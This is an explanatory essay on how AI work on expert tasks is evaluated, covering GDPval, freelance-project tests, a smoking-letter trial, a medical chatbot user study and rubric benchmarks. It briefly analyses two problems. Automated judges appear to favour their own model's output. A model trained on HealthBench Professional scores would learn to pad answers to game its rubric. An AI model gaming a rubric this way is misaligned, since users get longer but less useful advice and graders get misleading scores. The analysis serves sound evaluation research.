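Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each they took the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, usually five. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, pharmacists and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI has released five per occupation, and the published scores come from those 220.

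A task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the professional's deliverable. In an example from Patwardhan and colleagues (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for reserving accommodation at the club. According to the request, the concierge team will use the document as its official reference, and it must work in print and on screen. Two attached files contain the steps and the screenshots. Neither the model nor the judge has to guess the document's audience or use.

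Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then checked that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied, and a third reviewer worked with the task's writer on revisions. Experts who later graded the work considered 89% of the tasks well specified and 8% underspecified. GDPval avoids missing context mainly by supplying it in advance, which few people do when they ask a chatbot for something.

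To see how much this helps, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. Experts judged GPT-5's work worse on these versions. But most of what the researchers removed was guidance on doing the job, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model performs without being told who the reader is. The test also used an earlier set of tasks, so its scores are hard to compare with the main ones.

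### How far the graders agreed

The researchers recruited additional experts from each occupation to rank the unlabelled deliverables and explain their choices. The experts knew the work and had the context, but they hadn't asked for the deliverables themselves. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

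A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

so a tie against a win earns half credit. On this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha, reasoning that their verdicts fall on an ordered scale. This is a weak reason, because alpha and weighted kappa both allow for ordered scales. Two experts who chose at random, in the same proportions as each other, would score at least 50% on this measure, so the experts' agreement corrected for chance is at most about 0.42. The automated grader's five-point shortfall is also more significant relative to that baseline. If guessing scores 50%, the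 experts beat it by 20.8 points and the grader by 15.7, so the grader loses about a quarter of the experts' advantage over guessing.

The automated grader agreed less with experts when grading the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to models' tendency to favour their own output. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example because they required internet access or software written in a language other than Python. They still recommend expert grading.

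### What a win is worth

In the original 2025 results, experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than the professional's. By the 2026 presentation, the top model had reached roughly 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe blind comparison by experts as their main grading method, so the 74% presumably also reflects human judgments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes scores from the public GDPval leaderboard, describes the grading the same way.

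These percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model needs more than 50% to match the professionals. For example, if two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of comparisons. The model that scored 74% lost only 26% of comparisons, so it must have won more often than it lost unless nearly half were ties.

The newest rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and has adapted OpenAI's tasks. Its ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap d between two ratings gives the higher-rated side's expected share of wins:

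expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. A nine-point lead implies winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are practically level. The ratings compare models with each other. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) gave that model an expected win rate of over 85% against its predecessor. The ratings can't be converted into a win rate against professionals. Expert grading would cost an estimated $94,000 or more per model, so experts probably didn't grade such a long list, and the ratings probably come from an automated judge.

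A model's rating also depends on how long it works. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of the test. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

A model's work can be usable even when an expert judges it worse than a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at deliverables from GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. These experts preferred the model's work in about 23% of ratings, found it acceptable but weaker in about 48%, and found it unfit for use in 29%. The unfit work included about 3% of all the ratings where the result would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

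This matters for the researchers' estimate of how much time a model could save. They imagine a professional who has GPT-5 try a task once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result and redoes the whole task if it is worse than a professional's. With a win rate of 39%, the average time is

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

compared with 404 minutes without the model. Since about half of the losing work was usable, the real saving could be larger. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the rare catastrophic error, which could cancel many such savings.

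### Looks, alternatives and second drafts

An expert may choose a deliverable because it looks better. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Experts tended to favour Claude for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. The file types also came from different occupations and tasks, so these results do not isolate the effect of format.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work, including by converting each page to an image and looking at it. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also covered correctness, so layout may not account for the whole gain in win rate.

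Bad layout can be a legitimate reason to reject a response. If a black square replaces the minus sign in a storage temperature, the pharmacist's page is dangerous. But a well-formatted page with the wrong temperature is just as dangerous, and a single preference doesn't show whether the grader noticed the number. Graders' written reasons are therefore almost as important as their verdicts.

Grading against a single reference deliverable also treats one good way of doing the task as if it represented all of them. A judge who wants the student's mRNA summary to cover the whole field will prefer a broad reference to a model's selective summary, but might also have preferred it to a selective summary by a second specialist. Comparing two professionals' work on each task would show how often competent work loses, but GDPval has only one reference per task.

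A professional can usually ask the client questions and send a second draft. GDPval gives the model everything at the start and grades its first attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also exclude work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, special software or communication with other people. It is unclear which way these choices bias the scores, because a full brief makes the job easier, but without revisions a small, easily corrected fault can decide the comparison.

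### Would a client accept it?

Satisfying a client is a different standard from beating a professional, and in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a test closer to the client's decision. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, each with its original brief, input files and finished work. The projects, which include architecture, product design, video and data analysis, took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

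Evaluators compared the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. They could answer that it was unacceptable, that it satisfied the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or that it did so and was better overall. Three people judged each deliverable, and the majority decided. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

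Manus, the best AI agent in October 2025, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones. The agents tested are now a year old, and current ones may do much better.

GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of these freelance projects, but its win rate on GDPval was 39%. The stricter test is only one possible reason for the gap. The projects were also longer and involved more design, audio and video. Many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One common fault was a video that lasted a few seconds when the brief required several minutes.

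The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts, but nearly everything failed, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. If each evaluator accepted 4% of deliverables, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.27. When evaluators judged which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable, or called them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as the work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to decide on acceptance, which may be enough to spot a broken file but seems short for checking a competent engineering design.

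The test also differs from a real sale. A client might accept work slightly worse than the freelancer's, particularly for less money, but the evaluators' scale required work at least as good. The evaluators also had to imagine the client, so they could not know what the real one had left out of the brief. Discussion with the client might have revealed this, but the test excluded projects that needed it.

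### Letters that were meant to stop people smoking

Researchers can evaluate a response by its outcome, without grading the text, if they give it to its intended readers and measure what they do. This is much as Spärck Jones proposed checking whether librarians made the right purchases based on a summary. For the pharmacist's page, a hospital could count how many deliveries the staff store correctly with and without it.

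An early and unusually thorough example is STOP, a program that wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking. It chose the contents of each letter from the smoker's answers to a four-page questionnaire. Its developers, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, describe how they tested it in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*. They contacted 7,427 patients of general practices in Aberdeen, and 2,553 smokers took part. They randomly assigned each smoker to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or just a note of thanks. The standard letter was essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire, so comparing it with the tailored letters tested the tailoring itself.

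Six months later, 154 people said that they had stopped smoking. The researchers asked them for saliva samples to test for traces of nicotine, and could confirm only 89 of the claims. Another 33 people had started smoking again before they could give a sample. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) report the confirmed results for each group in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*.

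| Group | Confirmed as having stopped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% | 2.3–4.7% |
| Standard letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% | 3.0–5.8% |
| Thank-you note only | 22 of 850 | 2.6% | 1.5–3.7% |

The tailored letters did no better than the standard one. Lennox and colleagues conclude that the standard letter was effective, but the evidence is borderline. After they adjusted for differences between the groups, people who got the standard letter were 66% more likely to stop than people who got no letter, with an interval from 4% less likely to 186% more likely.

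A survey of readers would have made the tailored letters look better. At the follow-up, 64% of their recipients remembered getting one and 29% had kept it, compared with 46% and 19% for the standard letter. These answers should be read with caution, since about a fifth of the people who received no letter also said they remembered one. Readers did not rate the tailored letters as significantly more useful or relevant than the standard letter.

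The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or £30 per participant. It had to be large because few people stop smoking. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 95% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Lennox and colleagues planned for rates of 8% and 13%, which requires about 590 people per group. The actual rates were much lower and closer together. Confirming a true difference between 3.5% and 4.4% would take about 7,300 people per group, and at £30 per person, the two groups would cost about £440,000.

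The result also doesn't show why tailoring failed. Reiter and colleagues suggest that a letter from the doctor may matter more than its contents, or that a questionnaire reveals too little about a person's life. The program may also have tailored the letters badly. Because it followed a popular theory of how people give up smoking, it included practical advice on stopping in only about a third of them, whereas every standard letter had such advice. Tailoring might have helped heavy or discouraged smokers, but too few of them stopped for the trial to show whether it did. An expert's written criticism could have identified the missing advice for far less money, though it would not have measured the effect on smokers.

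### Good advice that people could not use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose what to do and name any relevant conditions. Three groups each had one chatbot to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

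When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

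Information was lost both when participants described the scenario and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The conditions in participants' final lists were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

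Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap in identifying conditions may be somewhat exaggerated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so the models would have had an advantage if their lists were longer. The gap in choosing the level of care avoids this problem and is much smaller, at least about 12 points. The models date from 2024, and nobody in the study was actually ill. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues point out that higher test scores may not help real users.

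Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were only weakly related to people's choices about care and unrelated to the conditions people named. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten attempts at choosing the level of care were either all right or all wrong.

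### Why such trials are rare

Cost is part of the explanation, but less than the STOP trial suggests. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 overall, which is less than most rounds of expert grading. They needed doctors only to write the scenarios and supply the answers, and could reuse both with a newer model. They measured decisions about imaginary illnesses. Following real patients would take longer and cost more, and researchers could not ethically let them act on dangerous advice.

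Trials are also slow compared with the pace at which developers replace models. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three they tested. A disappointing result may also give developers little help in improving a program, as STOP's developers found. In *Lessons from a failure*, they note that AI researchers rarely publish negative results, so there may have been more such trials than the literature shows.

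Much expert work has no suitable outcome to measure. STOP had thousands of readers and a saliva test, and Bean and colleagues had answers that three doctors agreed on. The student's mRNA summary has only one reader. It may lead her to choose a particular carrier, but it could take years to find out whether she chose well, and the result will depend as much on her laboratory work as on the summary.

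## Scoring against written criteria

The student can't wait years to learn whether a summary led her to the right carrier. But a specialist can write down what a good summary should contain before any model writes one, and other people or a program can then check each response against this rubric. The specialist does most of the work at the start, writing criteria that can be reused for each new model.

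Checking a response against written criteria also takes less knowledge than judging it as a whole. It takes knowledge of the field to judge whether a summary of mRNA delivery is good, but anyone with a list of the approved products can check whether the summary gives a storage temperature for each one.

### How the points add up

A rubric usually gives each criterion a number of points, with negative points for things that a response should not do. The score is then

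score = (points for criteria met − penalties incurred) / total positive points

Suppose the pharmacist's rubric has three criteria worth 8, 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 6. A summary that meets the first and third criteria and incurs the penalty gets 8 + 3 − 6 = 5 points out of 16, or 31%. The 16 points come only from the three criteria, and a summary that meets none of them but incurs the penalty scores below zero.

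The student could use the same criteria but would give them different weights.

| | Pharmacist's weight | Student's weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the storage temperature of every approved product | 8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Lists the common side effects | 5 | 4 | No | No |
| Says which carriers reach organs other than the liver | 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Presents the disputed lung result as settled | −6 | −8 | Yes | No |
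| **Score with the pharmacist's weights** | | | 5/16 (31%) | 3/16 (19%) |
| **Score with the student's weights** | | | 4/16 (25%) | 10/16 (63%) |

Summary A wins with the pharmacist's weights and Summary B wins with the student's, although the texts and the yes-or-no answers in the table are the same in both cases. Even if judges agreed on which criteria each summary meets, the winner would still depend on whose weights the researchers used.

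### Doctors' criteria for 5,000 conversations

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) applies this method to 5,000 realistic health conversations. Hundreds of doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own list, so the criteria for someone who may need an ambulance can differ completely from those for a doctor who wants help with clinical notes. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets, and the formula above gives the score.

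Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, calling grading against doctors' written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors matched each other's. This agreement supports using GPT-4.1 to check criteria, but it isn't evidence that the criteria were right, because GPT-4.1 and the doctors worked from the same lists.

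OpenAI also released a subset called HealthBench Consensus, which, according to The Decoder, contains only highly validated criteria. This suggests that there is less agreement on the remaining criteria. A second doctor might have written a noticeably different list for the same conversation.

A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, also uses criteria written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful behaviour. To penalise length, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, on a scale where full marks are 100.

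Writing new criteria for every conversation is slow, and a fixed set of conversations can't cover every medical problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems with RubricsTree, a pool of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for assistants that use personal health data, such as sleep and heart-rate records. A panel of experts led by a doctor wrote the criteria after reviewing 4,000 real queries. For each new query, a language model picks the relevant criteria from the pool, which saves writing a new list but means that a model, not a doctor, decides what matters for the person asking.

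### Who decides what a good response contains

Rubric-based benchmarks differ most in where their criteria come from. PaperBench, which has AI agents replicate research papers, developed its rubrics with help from each paper's authors, who are experts on that exact work. Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts, ending in requirements that a judge can mark as pass or fail.

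In ProfBench, the specialist who wrote the request also wrote the criteria, so a rubric can include what that person wanted but didn't state. XpertBench also uses weighted criteria for professional tasks. ExpertLongBench (2025) instead has one checklist for each type of document. Its automated judge extracts the information for each checklist item from both the response and a reference document, then compares the two. This avoids writing a new rubric for each task, but it makes the reference the standard for what counts as right.

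ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) attributes many of the agents' failures to missed implicit context, meaning things that the rubric required but the request did not mention. This can be a fair test, since a good professional infers a lot from a short request. But a rubric may also contain context that only its writer knew. If the pharmacist's rubric requires advice on refreezing and her request never mentions a ward, a low score could mean that the model inferred too little or that she told it too little.

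DRBench Pro makes the criteria even harder to guess. Huang and colleagues had a language model build a tree of linked Wikipedia topics and turn each link into a criterion. They told it to write the requests like a thoughtful non-expert, without revealing what the criteria covered. One request was about roguelikes, computer games in which the player explores randomly generated dungeons. One of its criteria was about predefined seeds, the starting values from which a program can generate a large world. Huang and colleagues call this an "optional technical extension", and someone who wanted a history of these games might not miss it, but a report that leaves it out loses credit.

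### Deciding whether a response meets a criterion

Once the criteria exist, judges can agree very well on whether a response meets them. In DRBench Pro, annotators marked each of the 3,695 report-criterion pairs as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the two independent labels for each pair agreed with a kappa of 0.841.

The task made agreement easier because the annotators only had to compare a short statement with a longer text. They were to mark a criterion as satisfied only if the report stated the required point or clearly paraphrased it, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. They didn't have to decide whether the point was important or whether a reader would have wanted it. The 3,695 pairs came from only 12 reports, so the figure is better evidence about this kind of criterion than about how agreement varies between reports.

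### Deciding which criteria to write

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) let graders write their own rubrics. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions about business-school cases, which are accounts of decisions facing real or fictional firms. The official rubrics come from the solutions that publishers supply to instructors. A language model turned each solution into a list of equally weighted criteria.

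To check these rubrics, three people trained to grade business cases read the case, the question and the instructor's solution. Each then wrote a rubric and used it to grade a model's answer, before seeing the official rubric or score. All three graded the same ten answers. Their scores for one of these answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

That was the extreme case, but large differences were common. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The graders had all read the same instructor's solution and would probably have disagreed more without it.

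They also divided the work into different numbers of criteria. Rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6. If all criteria have equal weight, this difference can change the score even when the graders want the same things. One of the benchmark's questions asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker. Suppose one grader has four criteria, including a correct valuation. An answer that fails only on the valuation scores 75%. Another grader has the same other three criteria but splits the valuation into cash flows, discount rate and final value. If the answer gets all of these wrong, it meets three of six criteria and scores 50%.

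The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the rubrics, because each grader used only their own. Two graders may also have read the same sentence of the answer differently. Having the graders swap rubrics and score the answers again would separate the two causes.

When the graders later saw the official rubrics, they rated all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96% of comparisons, they judged the official rubric to be either closely aligned with their own or different but valid. Patel and colleagues treat this as support for the benchmark. It is also a reason for caution, because several rubrics for the same question can seem reasonable to an expert and still produce very different scores, and asking experts whether a rubric is acceptable will not show how much the scores depend on which one is used.

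### When everyone uses the same list

A shared rubric removes disagreement about which criteria to use, but graders can still interpret those criteria differently. In *Exposía* (2026), Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues had instructors on a German university's computer science course grade 55 students' draft research proposals. Two instructors independently scored each draft on the same 36 criteria, most on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 2. The instructors had guidelines and some form of training, which for one group included weekly meetings about difficult cases. Their agreement was still low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.198.

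Alpha probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because on several criteria more than 90% of the drafts got the same score. Percentage agreement, with credit for near misses, averaged 0.79. By this measure, the instructors agreed least about content, with 0.62 for methodology, 0.76 for motivation and 0.77 for the general approach, compared with 0.97 for form and structure. Alpha, by contrast, was lowest for the proposals' basic details, at 0.00, and for language, at 0.10.

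Graders can notice the same fault and still score it differently. Proposals could earn up to 2 points for stating a clear research question. One student's draft described broad goals for using AI in cancer research but did not state a question. Both instructors noticed this, but one gave the draft a 1 and the other a 0.

The two agreement figures can't be compared directly because these students' proposals differ from DRBench Pro's reports in many ways. Still, the wording of the criteria seems likely to explain much of the gap. It is easier to judge whether a report mentions a fact than whether a research question is clear enough. An instructor could get almost perfect agreement by changing the criterion to "contains a sentence ending in a question mark", but the result wouldn't be useful.

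### The reader behind the weights

Researchers often give criteria equal weight to avoid having to defend any particular numbers. In RubricsTree, for example, the whole rubric has a weight of 1, which the program divides equally among the main branches, then among the parts of each branch, and so on down to single criteria. If nᵢ is the number of parts into which the branch above level i divides, a criterion's weight is

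weight = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/n_K

A rubric might have two equally weighted branches, one with ten criteria on medical skill and the other with two on the use of the person's own data. Each medical criterion then has a weight of 1/20 and each data criterion 1/4, five times as much. Whoever groups the criteria therefore sets their weights, perhaps without noticing, although Zhang and colleagues say that this method avoids the bias of setting weights by hand.

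Weights can strongly affect how well a rubric matches experts' opinions. Huang and colleagues had three people with PhD-level training rate six reports on each of 12 requests for breadth, depth and overall quality. The rank correlation between the rubric scores and the overall ratings was 0.60 when all criteria counted equally. It rose to 0.83 when the same verdicts were combined using weights that reflected each criterion's place in the tree. The sample is small, and rating breadth and depth may have led the raters to think about overall quality in those terms, which the weighted score also combines.

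Scores also depend on whether responses get partial credit. On BusinessCaseBench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on an average question, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The two scoring rules can rank subjects in opposite orders. With partial credit, the three main models averaged 84.4% on general management and 83.1% on accounting. When they had to meet every criterion, they passed 26.5% of the general management questions and 45.4% of the accounting ones.

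An all-or-nothing rule also makes the score depend on the length of the rubric. If a response has an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it will meet all of them 59% of the time when there are five and 12% of the time when there are twenty. A consultant who can fix a weak paragraph before sending the report may care more about partial credit, while someone who has to use the response as it stands may need the all-or-nothing rule.

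A rubric score therefore depends on one view of who the reader is and what they need. That view shapes the choice of criteria, their grouping, their weights and the rule for partial credit. A published score of 63% partly measures how well the response suits the reader the rubric was written for, but you can't tell from the number who that reader is or how the criteria were chosen and weighted.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that every judge has such a reader in mind, and that writing a rubric at least records that choice. If an expert only says which summary is better, nobody else can see how much the storage temperatures counted, whereas with a rubric the student can object that 2 points out of 16 is too few or too many. If the researchers publish their verdicts on each criterion, she can apply her own weights without paying anyone to grade the responses again.

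This is a good reply, but it holds only if the rubric is published. Zhang and colleagues keep some of their clinical content private, and Patel and colleagues can't release all of their material because publishers own the cases. If a company reports only its model's average score on a private rubric, only its own staff can see the choices written into that rubric.

Some evidence also suggests that weights matter less when researchers average over many tasks. Huang and colleagues changed each setting in their weighting scheme and ranked 16 research agents again. Of the 120 pairs of agents, no more than two changed places by a clear margin. But all of these weights came from one scheme, designed to reward covering as much of the Wikipedia material as possible. Nobody tried weights for a reader who wanted a short report on the few points that mattered.

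Changing which model wrote the criteria made more difference. Claude Opus 5 came first on the original tasks and rubrics, which Claude Opus 4.8 had written. Huang and colleagues then had a different company's model, Kimi K2.6, write new tasks and rubrics on ten of the same subjects. Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Its average rank among four models went from 1.2 to 1.8, while Grok's went from 2.5 to 1.9. One explanation is that a Claude model tends to write rubrics that reward what another Claude model would write. Ten subjects are too few to be sure, and the tasks changed along with the criteria.

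### What the list leaves out

A rubric can only reward or penalise what its author thought of. Like DRBench Pro, BusinessCaseBench doesn't check a response for false, unsupported or irrelevant statements outside the criteria, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. Penalties help with errors that the author expected, such as presenting the lung result as settled, but language models also make mistakes that no specialist would think to list.

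Omissions can hurt good responses as well. One BusinessCaseBench question asks for a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between two drug companies. The rubric comes from one instructor's solution, so a well-argued opinion that reasoned differently could miss several of the rubric's points. All three main models failed the same 521 of the benchmark's 8,369 criteria. Patel and colleagues count these as the universally hard part of the test. Some may instead be points that one instructor wanted and few others would expect, but the verdicts alone can't show which.

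Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics from their test of freelance projects because they, too, found faults that no criterion covered. Adding criteria reduces the problem but makes the rubric longer and, with equal weights, makes each important point count for less. A safeguard that takes less work would be to have a specialist read a sample of high-scoring responses without the rubric and write down anything seriously wrong. If the specialist often found serious faults, changing the weights would not be enough to fix the rubric.

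### Models that aim at the criteria

Rubrics are useful for training as well as testing, because they turn a vague aim such as "give good health advice" into points that a program can count. Zhang and colleagues put the criteria from RubricsTree into the instructions for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, or used them as feedback for improving an answer. HealthBench scores rose by between 18.6% and 66.4%. When they used the rubric as a reward in training Qwen models, scores rose by up to 66.7%.

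These are relative gains, so a rise from 30 to 50 points would count as 67%. They are still large, and the test was fairly demanding because HealthBench has its own criteria and the models were not simply learning its answer key. Instructions and feedback produced gains without changing the models' training, so much of that improvement probably came from telling the models what to include. A low HealthBench score may therefore partly reflect a model's failure to include what doctors expect without being told, which matters but is different from lacking medical knowledge.

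The results are weaker evidence that the advice improved for patients. RubricsTree and HealthBench both give points for including what doctors consider important. A model that learns to mention all of it would score well on both, even if the user couldn't find the one instruction that mattered. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to pick the right suggestion out of a chatbot's answer, and a longer list might make that harder.

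The length penalty in HealthBench Professional is meant to stop models from gaming the rubric by writing more, but it only reduces the incentive. Suppose a rubric has 50 positive points and a response has already used its allowance of 2,000 characters. Adding a 500-character paragraph lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100, while meeting one more criterion worth 5 of the 50 points raises it by 10. The paragraph therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of meeting such a criterion is above about 15%, so a model trained on these scores would learn to include paragraphs that are useless most of the time.

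## Restating and dividing the task so that it can be judged

A rubric leaves the request unchanged and gives the judge a list of criteria. Researchers can also change the task so that the judge has less to guess or weigh. The smallest change is to have experts describe their work in a fixed form, and the largest is to ask for a short answer that a program can check. Larger changes usually reduce the work of judging, but they also move the task further from what the pharmacist or the student needs.

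### A standard form for expert tasks

*DOLOMITES* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) collects writing tasks that experts do regularly, such as planning a lesson or drafting a petition. The researchers recruited 266 people in 25 fields, all with formal education in the field and at least three years' work experience. Each person described two tasks as if teaching a novice, using a five-part form. A task had to require expertise but no special equipment, come up at least every few months, and take between half an hour and a few days. The researchers kept 519 tasks.

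The pharmacist could fill in the form like this:

| Part of the form | The pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| **Objective** | Write a one-page guide to storing and handling mRNA products on the wards |
| **Procedure** | Read each product's label and recent safety notices, compare them with the ward's protocol, then write instructions for staff |
| **Input** | The products in stock, their labels and the current protocol |
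| **Output** | A table of storage temperatures, instructions for a delivery that thaws early, and side effects to report |
| **Notes** | Staff will not read the trials. A common mistake is to copy one product's temperature to another |

Two pharmacists judging a response to this restated task would have the same reader and use in mind. Like a TREC topic statement, the restated task puts the asker's intent in writing, but it also specifies what the finished document must contain.

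The form has an entry about early thawing only because the pharmacist has already had to deal with it. Malaviya and colleagues require that a task recur, which makes such entries more likely. This rule also excludes work like the student's, because she will choose a carrier only once and nobody can yet write down the procedure. The form therefore best suits routine work, where experts have already settled much of what makes a task ill-defined. It also gives the model some of the expertise, since a novice might not think to check the ward's protocol.

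Three other experts from the same field rated each task. They thought about 76% of the tasks were ones experts were likely to do, and about 61% would take between an hour and a week. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks are realistic, but not that the descriptions are complete.

Testing a model also requires a concrete case, such as a particular patient. The dataset has 1,857 such cases, each with an input and a reference output. Google models drafted them from web pages, and the expert who had described the task corrected each draft. The experts' edits lengthened the average example by about half, and in a sample of 100 examples, they had added facts to 88 and altered facts in 65. Even so, these references may resemble model output more than references the experts wrote from scratch would.

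The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. An automated judge rated ten models on five qualities, and nine got their lowest score for technical depth. The worst outputs defined terms that experts already know, left out part of a section, or lacked concrete results and methods.

The project's findings about judging are less convincing. To test automated judges, Malaviya and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs themselves. The best automated judge, Claude 3 Opus, agreed with them on 67% of pairs, or 77% excluding ties. Two human judges agreed on 75% of 100 pairs. But the human judges were language-processing researchers, and the tasks included radiotherapy plans and chemical syntheses. The project had hundreds of experts to describe the tasks but did not use them for this check, so it is unclear whether these agreement rates would hold for people who could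 spot a dangerous plan.

### Letting the model ask first

A person can rarely fill in a form for every request. A model could instead ask the pharmacist who the summary is for, and she could answer in a few words. Her answer would also give the judge real context, unlike the invented follow-up answers in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

Benchmarks score a model's ability to ask for missing information in two main ways. Some grade the questions themselves. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), each request lacks crucial information, and a model loses 4 points out of 10 if its questions miss the most critical unknown. Others measure whether asking improves the result. *LHAW* (2026) removes parts of a complete task and compares agents' success with and without a user to ask. It reports how often agents ask, how many questions they ask, and the gain per question. An agent that asks four questions and raises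 its success rate from 30% to 50% gains 5 points per question. An agent that asks one question and rises from 30% to 40% gains 10 points per question but finishes fewer tasks. The gain per question is useful for judging how well an agent uses the user's time, but only alongside the final success rate.

Recruiting real users is expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model simulate the user. If the task doesn't specify who will read the summary, the model might make up an audience, such as hospital managers. The agent would then write a good summary for managers and fail a test that was designed for a summary for ward staff.

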